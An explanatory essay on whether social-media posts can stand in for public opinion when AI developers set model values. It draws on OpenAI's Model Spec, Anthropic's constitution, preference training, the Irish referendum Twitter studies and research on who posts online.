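# Can social-media sentiment stand in for public opinion when setting values for AI systems?

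## What would it mean to take an AI system's values from social media?

AI chatbots answer moral, political and personal questions for very large numbers of people. Value specification means deciding and writing down how an AI system should behave, or choosing the data used to train it. A small number of companies do most of this work. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it wants the public to help. Social media is an obvious place to look for the public's views, because people there already argue about AI and about many of the subjects on which a chatbot must take some position. Taking an AI system's values from social media would mean treating posts there as evidence of what people want, and using that evidence to change what the system does.

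### How values get into a model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of writing. At that point it can continue a sentence in almost any voice, kind or vicious. Developers then train it further to behave in particular ways, guiding this training largely with written documents and preference data.

OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how it works. A few rules are hard limits that neither users nor businesses building on the model can lift, such as the rule against helping someone build a bomb. A larger set are defaults, which the model follows unless the user asks for something different. For example, the model avoids abuse by default, but it should generally go along with a user who asks for a roast. Hints in the conversation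 can override defaults about tone, but only an explicit instruction can override defaults about truthfulness and objectivity. The Spec also contains worked examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, and the answer marked as a violation raises ethical questions first. Plenty of people would prefer the second answer, so the example takes a side on values as well as style.

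In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Hardly anyone objects to any of these, and the hard decisions come when they conflict. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults, which users and developers can change. Public preferences would matter most for these defaults, since a user who never asks for anything else gets whatever the developer chose.

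Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and it relies less on rules and more on reasons. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two companies' documents. He finds that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic stresses character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision probably widened the contrast.

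The constitution affects the model's behaviour fairly directly. When Anthropic published the current version in January 2026, it explained that it uses the text at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training material: conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on that material. Changing one paragraph can therefore change thousands of training examples, but it does not guarantee that the model's behaviour will change. Both companies admit that their models depart from the text. OpenAI says this is partly because training lags behind revisions, can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation.

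Preference data are records of which of two or more responses people favoured. Developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call arguably the most common approach to alignment. In the usual version, people see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a score *s* such that the scores predict the choices:

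P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of bluntness, and training pushes the model towards bluntness with everyone, including people who would have preferred the gentle answer. If the developer had recruited different raters and only 40% of them preferred the blunt answer, the gap would be about −0.41 and training would push the model towards gentleness, whether or not either group of raters resembled the public.

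Social media posts could influence an AI system's values in two ways. Someone drafting the system's guidelines might read a summary of what people on social media want and change a default to match. Or an engineer might train the system directly on likes and upvotes as preference data, without anyone having to write the value down.

### What "collective" input adds

Without outside input, the people who write these documents are mostly employees. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Collective input adds the views of people who are neither employees nor consulted experts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit some of the September 2025 Spec changes to a public-input exercise called Collective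 Alignment.

The case for asking outsiders rests on a point that OpenAI concedes, that intelligence alone does not show which trade-offs to make between values. A model or a drafter could be more intelligent and still not know whether the tobacco entrepreneur should get a lecture. Publishing the document is a weaker step than collecting views on it, because people can read a rule without having had any say in it. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that Anthropic's framing of its constitution overstates the document's legitimacy and understates where the power to shape the model's behaviour really lies.

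A company that wants to give the public a say still needs some way of learning what the public thinks.

### Opinion, and the traces it leaves

Public opinion is the distribution of views in a defined population, including people who say nothing in public. If a town council plans to close the high street to cars, public opinion on the plan is the split among all the town's adults. A woman who dislikes the plan but never mentions it counts for as much as a man who writes to the paper every week. If the population also includes shoppers from the next village, the answer may change. The choice of population is much wider for an AI system, since it might be the product's users, the adults of one country, or everyone the system affects.

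Sentiment is how positive or negative the language of a post is, usually given as a number. "The high street was filthy and miserable again today" would get a low score, perhaps −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score does not measure the author's stance, which is whether they are for, against or neutral towards a named proposal or thing, such as the car ban. A resident who writes "I am furious that the council is dropping the car ban" is using angry language to support the ban.

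Selection is any process, intended or not, that makes some people more likely than others to appear in the data. If a council holds its consultation at two o'clock on a Tuesday, it will hear from pensioners and shopkeepers but few commuters.

Homophily is people's tendency to be linked to others like them. A keen cyclist in the town whose friends are mostly cyclists hears the plan praised all week and concludes that everybody loves it. Researchers can map such links on social media, and studies of tweets about two Irish referendums found that like-minded users cluster and that the tone of a user's posts correlates with the user's place in the network. Findings like these give the idea of reading opinion from posts much of its scientific appeal, but they describe only the people who posted.

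Pollsters generalize from the people they hear from to everyone else by using a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of inclusion. If the council draws 1,000 names at random from a complete register and all 1,000 people answer, supporters are no more likely to be picked than opponents, and the council can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. For a yes-or-no question, the standard error is at most √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so roughly 19 samples in 20 will land within about 3 points of the true figure. Real polls fall short of this because many people refuse to answer, and pollsters must then make assumptions about them. Social-media posts are not a probability sample to begin with, because people choose whether to post, for reasons that may include the very opinion under study, and nobody knows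 anyone's chance of appearing. If 40% of the town supports the ban, and each supporter is three times as likely to post about it as anyone else, supporters will outnumber opponents two to one among those who post. Collecting ten million posts instead of a thousand would reduce the random error but not this bias.

### Three jobs that posts might do

Whether the distortion matters depends on what the developer wants from the posts. The most ambitious use is estimating what share of people hold a view. For example, under the current Spec, Constantin reports, the model can take a side when a user asks and should otherwise approach questions objectively. If OpenAI wanted that default to follow the majority, it would need to know whether more than half the public supports it. In the town, the posts showed a two-thirds majority for something that most residents did not support, and an error like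 that would lead OpenAI to set the opposite default from the one most people want.

A developer might also use posts to detect that views or experiences are changing, which requires less accurate data. The share of favourable posters is the true share plus a bias, so the difference between two months is the change in the true share plus the change in the bias. If the bias stays the same, even a badly skewed set of posts can show a real shift. But the bias changes when a platform alters what it promotes or one camp leaves for a rival site, and the developer would mistake this for a change in opinion.

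AI systems do need some up-to-date signal of what people value. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of people and their personal AI assistants in which the people's values shift over time. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the user's current values. When that fraction is small, the estimate falls out of date, and because the assistant also influences the user, it pulls the user back towards old values. The researchers call this danger value lock-in. Each simulated assistant serves one person, so the result does not transfer directly to a rulebook for everybody, but a rulebook that its owners seldom revise could plausibly hold people to old values in a similar way.

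The least demanding use of social media is to find concerns that nobody thought to ask about. A single post can be enough. If a nurse describes how a chatbot's cheerful tone upset a dying patient, the developer learns of a problem, whether or not nurses post more than other people. OpenAI already lists confusions, edge cases and failures reported by the public among the things that prompt changes to the Spec. There are many unforeseen cases to find. In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic cites its earlier study of 700,000 conversations, which identified more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses, and accepts that no document can anticipate every value that might come up. But the nurse's post doesn't show whether the problem is rare or common, and a problem that troubles only people who never post will not turn up at all.

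### The case for using posts

The case for using social-media posts is stronger than a statistician might first think. Posts are plentiful, and once a developer has access to them, reading one more costs almost nothing. They are also unprompted, whereas a survey can only measure answers to questions that its designers thought of and worded. OpenAI's own request for comment has a related limit. Constantin notes that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance in the new Model Spec, which they can't answer well without knowing what that balance is. People can complain online about a preachy chatbot without ever having heard of the Spec.

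Posts also come in many languages, whereas a survey team must pay to translate and test its questions in each one. They can be collected quickly, which matters because the Spec changes often. OpenAI records revisions in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026, and the five-value version followed in October. The company usually aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of its present models. A careful survey across several countries could easily take longer than that to design, run and analyse, and the default in question may have changed by then.

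Developers rarely have a perfect poll on each of the hundreds of small decisions in a value document, so posts would usually replace the judgement of their own staff. Staff are a far narrower group than the users of any large platform, and they too are subject to selection and homophily. An advocate of using posts can accept that the sample is skewed and still argue that a skewed reading of millions of people is better than a guess by a few dozen. That argument fails only if the skew is so large, or so hard to see, that relying on posts would leave developers worse informed than ignoring them.

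## What did the tweets about two Irish referendums show?

Two Irish referendums, on same-sex marriage in 2015 and on abortion in 2018, offer a rare chance to measure how skewed a set of posts is. For each, researchers collected tweets about the question and worked out which side the people tweeting supported. Their findings can be compared with the official result, which shows how the whole electorate answered the same question in a secret ballot. A developer who reads posts about chatbots will have no such result to check them against.

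### From half a million tweets to 2,047 users

Ireland voted to legalise same-sex marriage on 22 May 2015, with 62% in favour. O'Sullivan, Garduño-Hernández and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating sentiment and social structure to determine preference alignments*, studied the Twitter debate around the vote. They obtained every tweet from 8 to 23 May that carried either of two neutral hashtags, #marref and #marriageref, which gave them 499,642 tweets by 144,007 users. Only 27% of the tweets were original, while 68% were retweets and 5% were replies. Most users posted very little, and a small number posted a great deal.

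O'Sullivan and colleagues measured sentiment with SentiStrength, a program with a list of 2,310 words and word stems rated as positive or negative. It gives each tweet a positive score from 1 to 5 and a negative score from −1 to −5. The researchers added the two, giving each tweet a final score between −4 and 4. The program has rules for negation, intensifying words and repeated letters, but it can still score a tweet wrongly, for example when the tweet contains a double negative. Fifty-five percent of the tweets scored zero, nearly all of them because the program found no emotional language. The researchers accepted that a single tweet's score is unreliable, so they averaged scores over many tweets.

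They then built a mention network, a map of users in which a link means that one named, answered or retweeted the other. They gave each link the average score of its tweets. They used only tweets from before referendum day because the result drew a lot of attention abroad. The network contained 40,812 users. The researchers kept those who had mentioned each other at least once, and then only those who belonged to one connected group in both the mention network and the network of who follows whom. That left 2,047 users, or 5% of the mention network.

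Such a severe cut was useful because it left much less noise in users' average scores. Those who remained had written an average of 34 mention tweets each, against nine in the full network. But the cut also removed nearly everyone who had tweeted once or twice and got no reply. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce a selection bias, particularly against quieter users on the less popular "no" side.

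### Tone and position in the network

For each of the 2,047 users, the researchers calculated the average sentiment of the mentions the user sent and of those the user received. The correlation between the two averages was 0.60, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The sentiment users received therefore accounts statistically for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in the sentiment they sent.

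To test whether chance could produce such a correlation, the researchers left every link in place but gave each one a new score, drawn at random from all the scores in the network. They recalculated the correlation and repeated this 1,000 times. The real correlation fell outside the range of the simulated ones, so the scores were not pure noise, even though a crude program had produced them.

A second test examined the links between users. The researchers labelled users as positive, negative or unknown by the average sentiment of the tweets they sent, and counted the links between each pair of types. They then reassigned the labels at random 1,000 times. The real mention network had more links between two positive users, and more between two negative users, than the random versions. It also had fewer links between positive and negative users, but that difference could have been due to chance.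 Other ways of dividing the users, such as above and below the median, gave similar results.

O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that similar sentiment can serve as a proxy for homophily in this debate. Their tests show that a user's tone is associated with the user's place in the network, at least among people who were already in conversation with each other. But reshuffling the same 2,047 users cannot show whether they resembled the electorate.

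### Three clusters and a missing fourth

To look for the two sides of the debate, the researchers next divided the mention network into 17 communities, groups whose members had many links with each other, and the follower network into seven. They then sorted users by their pair of communities, which produced 62 smaller groups. They dropped 49 of these because 20 users or fewer were too few for a dependable average. They merged the other 13 into three clusters according to the sentiment that members and their neighbours sent and received.

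The largest cluster had 1,064 users and the most positive tone. The second had 604 users, and the third had 155 users and the least positive tone. Members of the second and third clusters posted about twice as many mention tweets as members of the first. After reading a sample of accounts from each cluster, the researchers named the clusters, in that order, Passive Yes, Active Yes and Active No.

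The difference in tone between the two Yes clusters had a lot to do with whom their members addressed. Active Yes users spent much of their time arguing with Active No users, and more than half of each cluster was negative on average when writing to the other. Passive Yes users mostly retweeted and talked to each other, in friendly terms. Someone who ranked users by sentiment alone could easily have mistaken the most combative supporters of same-sex marriage for lukewarm ones.

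For the check, the researchers drew 358 users at random from the three clusters and read each user's profile and all their tweets in the data, without knowing the user's cluster. They judged that 303 supported "yes" and 26 supported "no". The other 29 were unaligned, such as automated accounts, institutions and impartial journalists. Predicting "yes" for users in either Yes cluster and "no" for users in Active No would have been right for 320 of the 358, or 89%.

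That figure overstates the method's success, because labelling every account "yes" would have been right 85% of the time. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two sides so that the larger side doesn't dominate. In an appendix to the preprint, O'Sullivan and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 81%, which they calculated by averaging the share of correct labels in the Yes clusters (297 of 326) and in the No cluster (23 of 32). Balanced accuracy is usually calculated from the share of each side's supporters who were labelled correctly. Those shares were 297 of the 303 "yes" supporters and 23 of the 26 "no" supporters, which average about 93% if the unaligned accounts are left out. With only 26 "no" supporters in the sample, neither figure is precise, but the method clearly separated the two sides well.

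In the same hand check, 92% of the 329 users who took a side supported "yes", compared with 62% of voters in the referendum. Random error can't explain this gap of 30 percentage points, which is 11 times the standard error of about 2.7 points that a random sample of 329 voters would have had.

O'Sullivan and colleagues point out the discrepancy and think selection bias probably caused it. They also note that there was no Passive No cluster, and warn that the data may be missing a silent group of "no" supporters. Their filter, which required mutual mentions, may have removed these people, or less active "no" supporters may have stayed out of the discussion or off Twitter, where only about a quarter of Irish adults had an account.

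A developer would want to know which explanation is right, because a more inclusive analysis of the same tweets would recover the missing voters if the filter had removed them, but not if they never tweeted. Examining a sample of the 38,765 users whom the filter removed would have helped decide between the two explanations, but the researchers sampled only from the clusters.

### The abortion vote

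Three years later, on 25 May 2018, Ireland voted by 66.4% to 33.6% to repeal the Eighth Amendment, the clause in its constitution that prohibited abortion. Pena, MacCarron and O'Sullivan (2025), in *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, applied a simpler version of the earlier method to this debate, leaving out the data on who follows whom, which is hard to collect.

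This time there were no neutral hashtags covering the whole argument, so the researchers had to choose partisan ones. They began with #repealthe8th and #retainthe8th, then added #together4yes, #savethe8th and #loveboth, which the same users favoured. The additions brought in 64% of the final tweets and 43% of the users. Who was studied therefore depended heavily on the search terms, and a developer searching for opinions about chatbots would have the same problem. The final collection held 688,903 tweets by 188,928 users, and four-fifths of the tweets were retweets. The researchers collected the data some years after the vote, so they may have missed tweets deleted since then.

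The filter again removed most users. Of the 177,324 users who had mentioned anyone, 4,967 had at least one mutual mention, and 3,977 of those belonged to the largest group in which a chain of mentions led from every user to every other. Pena and colleagues say they wanted a compact network of the most active and interconnected users and did not aim to analyse everyone. They scored the tweets with AFINN, a different word list, made for short online posts. The correlation between sent and received sentiment was 0.47, lower than in 2015 but again far from any value in 1,000 random reshuffles. Links between users with similar sentiment were again more common than expected by chance, and this time links between positive and negative users were clearly less common than expected.

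To find the two sides, the researchers tried eight standard community-detection algorithms. The one that scored best on the usual measure of quality divided the network into 13 communities. They chose the runner-up, which produced many tiny communities and two large ones, because the large ones matched the two sides of a referendum. This choice was sensible, but it relied on knowing the number of sides in advance. They labelled the large community with the more positive tone "yes" (2,954 members) and the other "no" (463 members).

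They measured the separation between the two with an index of assortative mixing:

r = (share of links inside communities − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The index is 0 when links stay inside a community no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when every link does. About 94% of the links among members of the two communities stayed inside one of them, but because one community is so much bigger than the other, about 87% would have done so by chance. Pena and colleagues report an index of 0.83. Their link counts for the two communities give only about 0.55, so they presumably calculated the index on a different set of links. Both values are well above those from their random simulations, which never exceeded 0.2.

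Three people then read the tweets of 780 users and labelled which side each user was on. According to the appendix of the preprint, Pena and colleagues dropped 38 of these users because their tweets didn't reveal a side. For the remaining users, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 90.9% against the labels. Simply counting whether a user's tweets carried more "yes" or more "no" hashtags did nearly as well, at 88.9%. The network and the sentiment scores are more useful where hashtags are neutral, as they were in 2015. On the marriage tweets from that year, the method reached 82.9%.

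Again, the sizes of the two communities did not match the vote. The "yes" community made up 86% of the two combined, 20 points above the "yes" share of the referendum vote.

Both gaps favoured the winning side, so the tweets would have correctly predicted the winner both times. But the size of the skew changed. The 2015 clusters contained 10.8 "yes" users for every "no" user, while the actual vote split 1.6 to 1. If everyone in those clusters voted the way their cluster leaned, "yes" voters were between six and seven times as likely as "no" voters to end up in the analysis. The same calculation for 2018 gives a factor of about three. The two studies used different hashtags and filters, which may explain much of the change. Still, an analyst in 2018 who corrected for the 2015 skew would have put support for repeal at 49% and forecast a narrow defeat for a proposal that won by nearly two to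 one.

### Sorting people is different from counting them

A method could classify about nine in ten users correctly and still miss the national result by 20 or 30 points for two reasons, only one of which has to do with the quality of the method.

The first is that sorting errors do not have to cancel out. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that a method that sorts most documents correctly can still be hugely biased about the share in each category. Suppose there are 1,000 posts about the town's car ban, half of them in favour. One program sorts 80% of the posts on each side correctly. It puts 100 posts from each side on the wrong side, so the errors cancel out and it estimates support at exactly 50%. A second program recognises every favourable post but only 70% of the hostile ones. It sorts more posts correctly overall,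 85%, but it counts 650 as favourable and so estimates support at 65%. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, confirm that sorting documents and then counting them can become more biased even as the percentage sorted correctly rises. Both papers recommend estimating the shares directly, without sorting each document first.

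The second reason is selection, which better software doesn't correct. It accounts for nearly all of the gap in the marriage study. The clusters placed 91% of the hand-checked users on the "yes" side. The human readers, who presumably made far fewer mistakes, placed 92% of those who took a side there. The sorting errors had almost cancelled out, and correcting them would have moved the estimate slightly further from the true 62%.

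Both teams wanted to find the two camps and see how they interacted, and for that the number of people in each camp matters little. Neither was trying to forecast a result, so it would be unfair to judge their methods as failed polls. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that their approach might be useful for modelling public opinion and for polling, but the 90.9% accuracy measures only how often the method put a user on the correct side. A company that wanted to set a default by majority preference would need to know what share of the public is on each side, and the accuracy figure doesn't help estimate that share unless the users resemble the public.

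### What could produce the correlation

Homophily is only one of several explanations for the pattern of sentiment in these networks. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the difficulty of telling them apart with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. If Ian jumps after his friend Joey, Joey's example may have inspired him. They may have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they share a taste for thrills that also attracts them to roller coasters. Or they may both have been on a bridge that was collapsing.

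On Twitter, the first possibility would mean that users pick up their tone from the people they talk to. The second and third are forms of homophily. The collapsing bridge is an example of what *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding, which arises because linked people often experience the same events. In May 2015, tweeting surged during two televised debates, and viewers who saw the same poor performance may well have complained about it in similar language without influencing each other.

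Shalizi and Thomas prove that, in general, researchers can't separate these explanations by looking at who posted first. Suppose that Niamh posts something angry on Monday and her friend Tom does the same on Tuesday. If an unrecorded trait, such as a strong religious upbringing, affects both whom people befriend and how they post, then Niamh's post helps to predict Tom's even if Tom never read it. Her post is a clue to her upbringing, her friendship with Tom makes it likely that his was similar, and his upbringing affects what he writes. Including more of their earlier posts in the analysis doesn't remove the problem. To isolate influence, researchers would have to measure the relevant traits, make strong assumptions or run an experiment.

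Earlier studies of mood on Twitter were careful about why connected users are similar. *Happiness is assortative in online social networks* (2011) found that users who follow each other had similar levels of well-being, listed both homophily and the spread of moods as possible causes, and left the question to future research. The work on the Irish networks has become less cautious. In *Dynamics of temporal influence in polarised networks*, Pena, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) describe the two referendum studies as having shown strong homophilic behaviour that led to the observed polarisation. The referendum studies did show that similar users were linked, but their tests cannot determine why.

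The answer affects how well posts measure opinion. If users copy their friends, a thousand posts contain fewer than a thousand independent judgements, so the effective sample is smaller. If users choose friends who already agree with them, their judgements may be independent, but a search that starts from one group's favourite hashtag will mostly return that group's posts.

Quarrels could also explain part of the correlation. Two opponents who insult each other both send and receive negative tweets, so they raise the correlation just as two friends exchanging compliments do. They also add to the links between negative users, even though they disagree. Active Yes and Active No users had hostile exchanges of this kind, so the surplus of links between negative users is weak evidence of shared opinion.

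Retweets also affect the averages. Suppose Niamh writes, "Wonderful evening canvassing with @Sean", which scores +2, and Tom retweets it. Niamh's tweet counts as a mention of Sean, and Tom's retweet counts as a mention of Niamh, both with a score of +2. The score of Niamh's words is now included in her sent average, her received average and Tom's sent average. This makes Niamh's two averages more alike, and it makes Niamh and Tom look like a linked pair with similar sentiment, although only Niamh wrote anything.

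This was common. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' figures for traffic within and between their three clusters, 72% of the mention tweets were retweets. Pena and colleagues must also have counted retweets as mentions, since they found 177,324 users who had mentioned somebody but had only about 141,000 tweets that weren't retweets. The randomisation tests don't correct for this copying. They give every link a fresh score, so a retweet in the simulated networks no longer has the same score as the original, and copying alone could make the real correlation stand out.

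In defence of the studies, the evidence suggests that people mostly choose to retweet things they agree with. Pena and colleagues traced how individual tweets spread from user to user and found 2,918 chains with at least ten users whose side they knew. Each side supplied more than a quarter of those users in only two of these chains. Replies crossed between the sides more often. In the marriage debate, Active Yes users replied to Active No users 1,948 times but retweeted them only 601 times. An earlier study of American politics, *Political Polarization on Twitter* by Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011), found the same contrast, with a retweet network that split sharply by party and a mention network that did not.

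Retweets are therefore good evidence of which camp a user belongs to, which probably explains much of the method's success in sorting people. But they don't reliably show that many people independently expressed the same feeling, so a developer who counted each retweet as a separate opinion would give extra weight to the most retweeted authors.

Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Bliss, Kloumann and colleagues (2011), in *Twitter reciprocal reply networks exhibit assortativity with respect to happiness*, built a network from nearly 40 million pairs of messages and replies, linking two users only if each had replied to the other within the same period. They scored each user's words on a scale from sad to happy. Linked users had similar scores, and the similarity weakened but persisted between users two and three links apart. The similarity disappeared when the researchers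 shuffled the scores among users. On their measure, vocabulary overlap averaged 0.27 for linked users and 0.17 for random pairs. They considered this difference too small to explain the result, though it may explain some of it. The study suggests that tone clusters even in a network that retweets did not create, although it measured happiness rather than opinions about a referendum.

Other researchers could test how much of the correlations of 0.60 and 0.47 would remain without retweets. Beguerisse Diaz (2017) deposited the identifiers of all 499,642 tweets in a public archive, under the title *Irish marriage referendum tweets 2015*. Retrieving the texts has become harder because Twitter, now called X, has closed the service that gave academics access. Researchers who had the texts could simply remove the retweets, rebuild the network and calculate the correlation again.

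## Who posts, and who is missing?

A retired bus driver might dislike the way chatbots flatter people. A developer who studies social media will count her view only if she uses a platform the developer studies, posts about chatbots there, and uses a word or forum the developer tracks. Her post must then get past the developer's filters. If the developer looks at likes or popular posts, the platform must also have shown her post to enough people.

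Small differences between the people who drop out at each step and those who stay can badly skew the final data, because the differences multiply. In the Irish marriage study, "yes" voters were six to seven times as likely as "no" voters to reach the final analysis. Being 45% more likely to get through each of five steps would produce that gap (1.45⁵ ≈ 6.4).

### Joining a platform and speaking up

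Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,022 US adults between February and June 2025. It found that 84% used YouTube, 71% Facebook, 50% Instagram and 37% TikTok. Even fewer used Reddit or X, although researchers like both sites because most posts there are public text.

People who use X and Reddit differ from the rest of the country. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two rounds of the American National Election Studies, large surveys based on probability samples of addresses. Both sites had more men than women and attracted the most highly educated users. Between the two rounds, the share of people who used no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over, and by about 7 points among those under 30.

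Many social media users don't actively post. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 89% of adult internet users in Britain are on at least one platform, but only 49% of adult social media users actively post, share or comment. That is about 44 in every 100 adult internet users. The 49% was down from 61% in 2024, though Ofcom warns that a change of method makes the trend only indicative. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had stopped posting altogether, and others preferred posts that soon disappear, which a developer collecting data later would miss.

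A minority of users write nearly all the posts. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021) found that the most active quarter of US adults on the site wrote 97% of all tweets by US adults. The average member of this quarter tweeted 97 times as much as the average member of the rest. Pew Research Center (2024) found a similar pattern on TikTok, where the top quarter produced 98% of publicly accessible videos.

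Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments on South Korea's largest news site. The most active 10% of commenters wrote half of them. That figure understates the inequality among readers because it leaves out everyone who never commented. Commenting was most concentrated among a few people on political news and the most popular stories, and the concentration rose sharply during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more likely to be hostile, according to the software that classified the comments. Frequent commenters therefore dominate most when public interest is highest, which is probably also when a developer would most want to consult the public.

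A developer can reduce this imbalance by counting each author once, but the sample will still leave out people who never post.

### Contested subjects attract committed people

Törnberg found that people on both Facebook and X posted more about politics when there was a larger gap between their feelings about their own party and the opposing one. Moderates and people with mixed feelings posted least.

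The mix of people posting can also change quickly. Törnberg weighted each respondent by how often they reported posting, then compared the shares of posts from Democratic and Republican voters. On Twitter (now X), Democrats led by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points, while the national vote moved by only about six. The site's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024, so much of the reversal came from Democrats who kept visiting but posted far less. A developer who used posts on X to track public opinion would have greatly overestimated how much it changed.

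Part of the reason may be that people post where they expect a friendly reception. In a Pew Research Center survey of X users who post about politics, 54% of Republicans said a major reason they do so is that their views feel welcome there, compared with 33% of Democrats.

Most decisions about a chatbot's defaults are less partisan than an election, so the skew in who posts about them may be smaller, or it may depend on something other than party, such as people's jobs.

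### Who posts about AI

Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, collected English-language tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 that named tools such as ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They looked for occupations in users' profiles and calculated how over- or under-represented each of the 30 most common ones was:

relative presence = (occupation's share of users tweeting about AI tools) / (occupation's share of users in a random sample of tweets)

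If teachers made up 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, their relative presence would be 2. Most of the occupations scored above 1, including lawyers, teachers and sales staff as well as people in IT. Only streamers, who broadcast live video, scored below 1.

Miyazaki and colleagues take this as a sign that AI interested people in a wide range of occupations. It also means that other people were under-represented, because the shares have to add up to the whole. These must mostly have been people whose profiles named none of the 30 occupations, presumably including many who were retired or unemployed and many who don't mention their work.

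The tweets were positive on the whole, and people in occupations with more exposure to AI tended to be more positive. Illustrators were exceptionally negative, mainly because they thought companies had used artworks unethically to build image generators. A developer looking for unforeseen concerns could have learned a lot from their tweets, but an estimate of public support based on the average tweet would have depended partly on how many illustrators and how many programmers happened to be tweeting.

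These data end four months after ChatGPT's release, and many more people have used AI since then. Ofcom found that by late 2025, 54% of UK adults and 79% of those aged 16 to 24 used AI tools. Young people therefore have more experience to post about, although this doesn't prove that they do most of the posting. The sex, age and country of people who post about AI are harder to determine, because few profiles state all three. Men are probably over-represented in discussions of AI on X and Reddit, because they outnumber women on both sites. A search limited to English also leaves out everyone who posts only in other languages.

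### What the search and the filters remove

A keyword search can miss people who posted about AI without using the search terms. Miyazaki and colleagues searched for product names, so they would have missed someone who complained about "the robot on my bank's website". Collecting posts from a forum such as r/ChatGPT requires no keywords, but the forum's members have chosen to discuss that one product.

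The researchers' filters then reduced 5.1 million tweets by 1.48 million users to 3.1 million tweets by 1.08 million users, removing about 40% of the tweets and 27% of the users. They had good reasons to filter, since some search terms had other meanings, some tweets mentioned a tool before anyone could use it, and some accounts looked automated.

Whether to exclude retweets is a harder choice. Miyazaki and colleagues excluded them, which prevents a popular author from counting many times but also removes people who express agreement only by retweeting. Retweeting was common in Pew Research Center's study, where retweets made up 49% of posts by the most active quarter of users and original posts only 14%. The Irish studies kept retweets, so a popular author could count many times.

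### Are the most visible users any more typical?

In *Political attitudes differ but share a common low-dimensional structure*, Vendeville, Yamashita and Ramaciotti (2026) found that the French X users who posted most were the least representative, but those with the most followers were not.

The researchers studied 978,050 accounts that followed members of the French parliament in February 2023. They estimated each user's politics from the members that user followed, then used experts' ratings of the parties to convert the results into scores from 0 to 10 on eight subjects, such as immigration. This method covers people who never post. They compared these users with 1,417 French respondents to the European Social Survey, a nationally representative survey.

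The X users were further to the right than the public and more opposed to immigration. To measure the gap on each subject, the researchers calculated how far people would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. They divided this by the largest possible distance, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means the two groups are at opposite ends. The gap was below 0.1 on European integration and above 0.4 on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. The second gap was larger because the public largely agreed that they should, while X users were much more spread out.

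On most subjects, the users who tweeted most and those who tweeted least were among the least representative. The users with the most followers were the closest to the public, except on direct democracy and, to a lesser extent, European integration. When the researchers weighted each user by visibility (tweets per day multiplied by followers), the X users as a group came closer to the public on most subjects.

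The most prolific users and the most visible ones are mostly different people. Vendeville and colleagues found that the vast majority of very active users were not very popular. Similarly, the most active quarter of users in Pew Research Center's study averaged 65 tweets a month but received just 37 likes and one retweet.

This result is encouraging for a developer who wants to use posts, but it depends on a coincidence. Vendeville and colleagues suggest that popular users were closer to the public because they were further to the left and more favourable to globalisation, while X users in general leaned the other way, so the two skews partly cancelled out. On a platform whose users already leaned left, giving more weight to people with many followers could make the estimate worse. The developer would need a survey to check whether the weighting had helped, and could then use the survey instead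 of the posts.

X users' views on different subjects were also more strongly correlated than survey respondents' views. The significant correlations between subjects had an average strength of 0.56 on X and 0.18 in the survey, so someone who knew the public only through X would greatly overestimate how well a person's view on one subject predicts their other views. Some of this difference probably comes from the method, because the researchers derived all eight of a user's positions from the same map of who follows whom, whereas survey respondents answered a separate question on each subject.

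The visibility measure leaves out the platform's ranking algorithm, which selects the posts each user sees. In a subsample with view counts, the measure still correlated at 0.92 with how often users' tweets were actually viewed. Ranking therefore may not have greatly changed who got seen on X in early 2023, though a few huge accounts could dominate that correlation.

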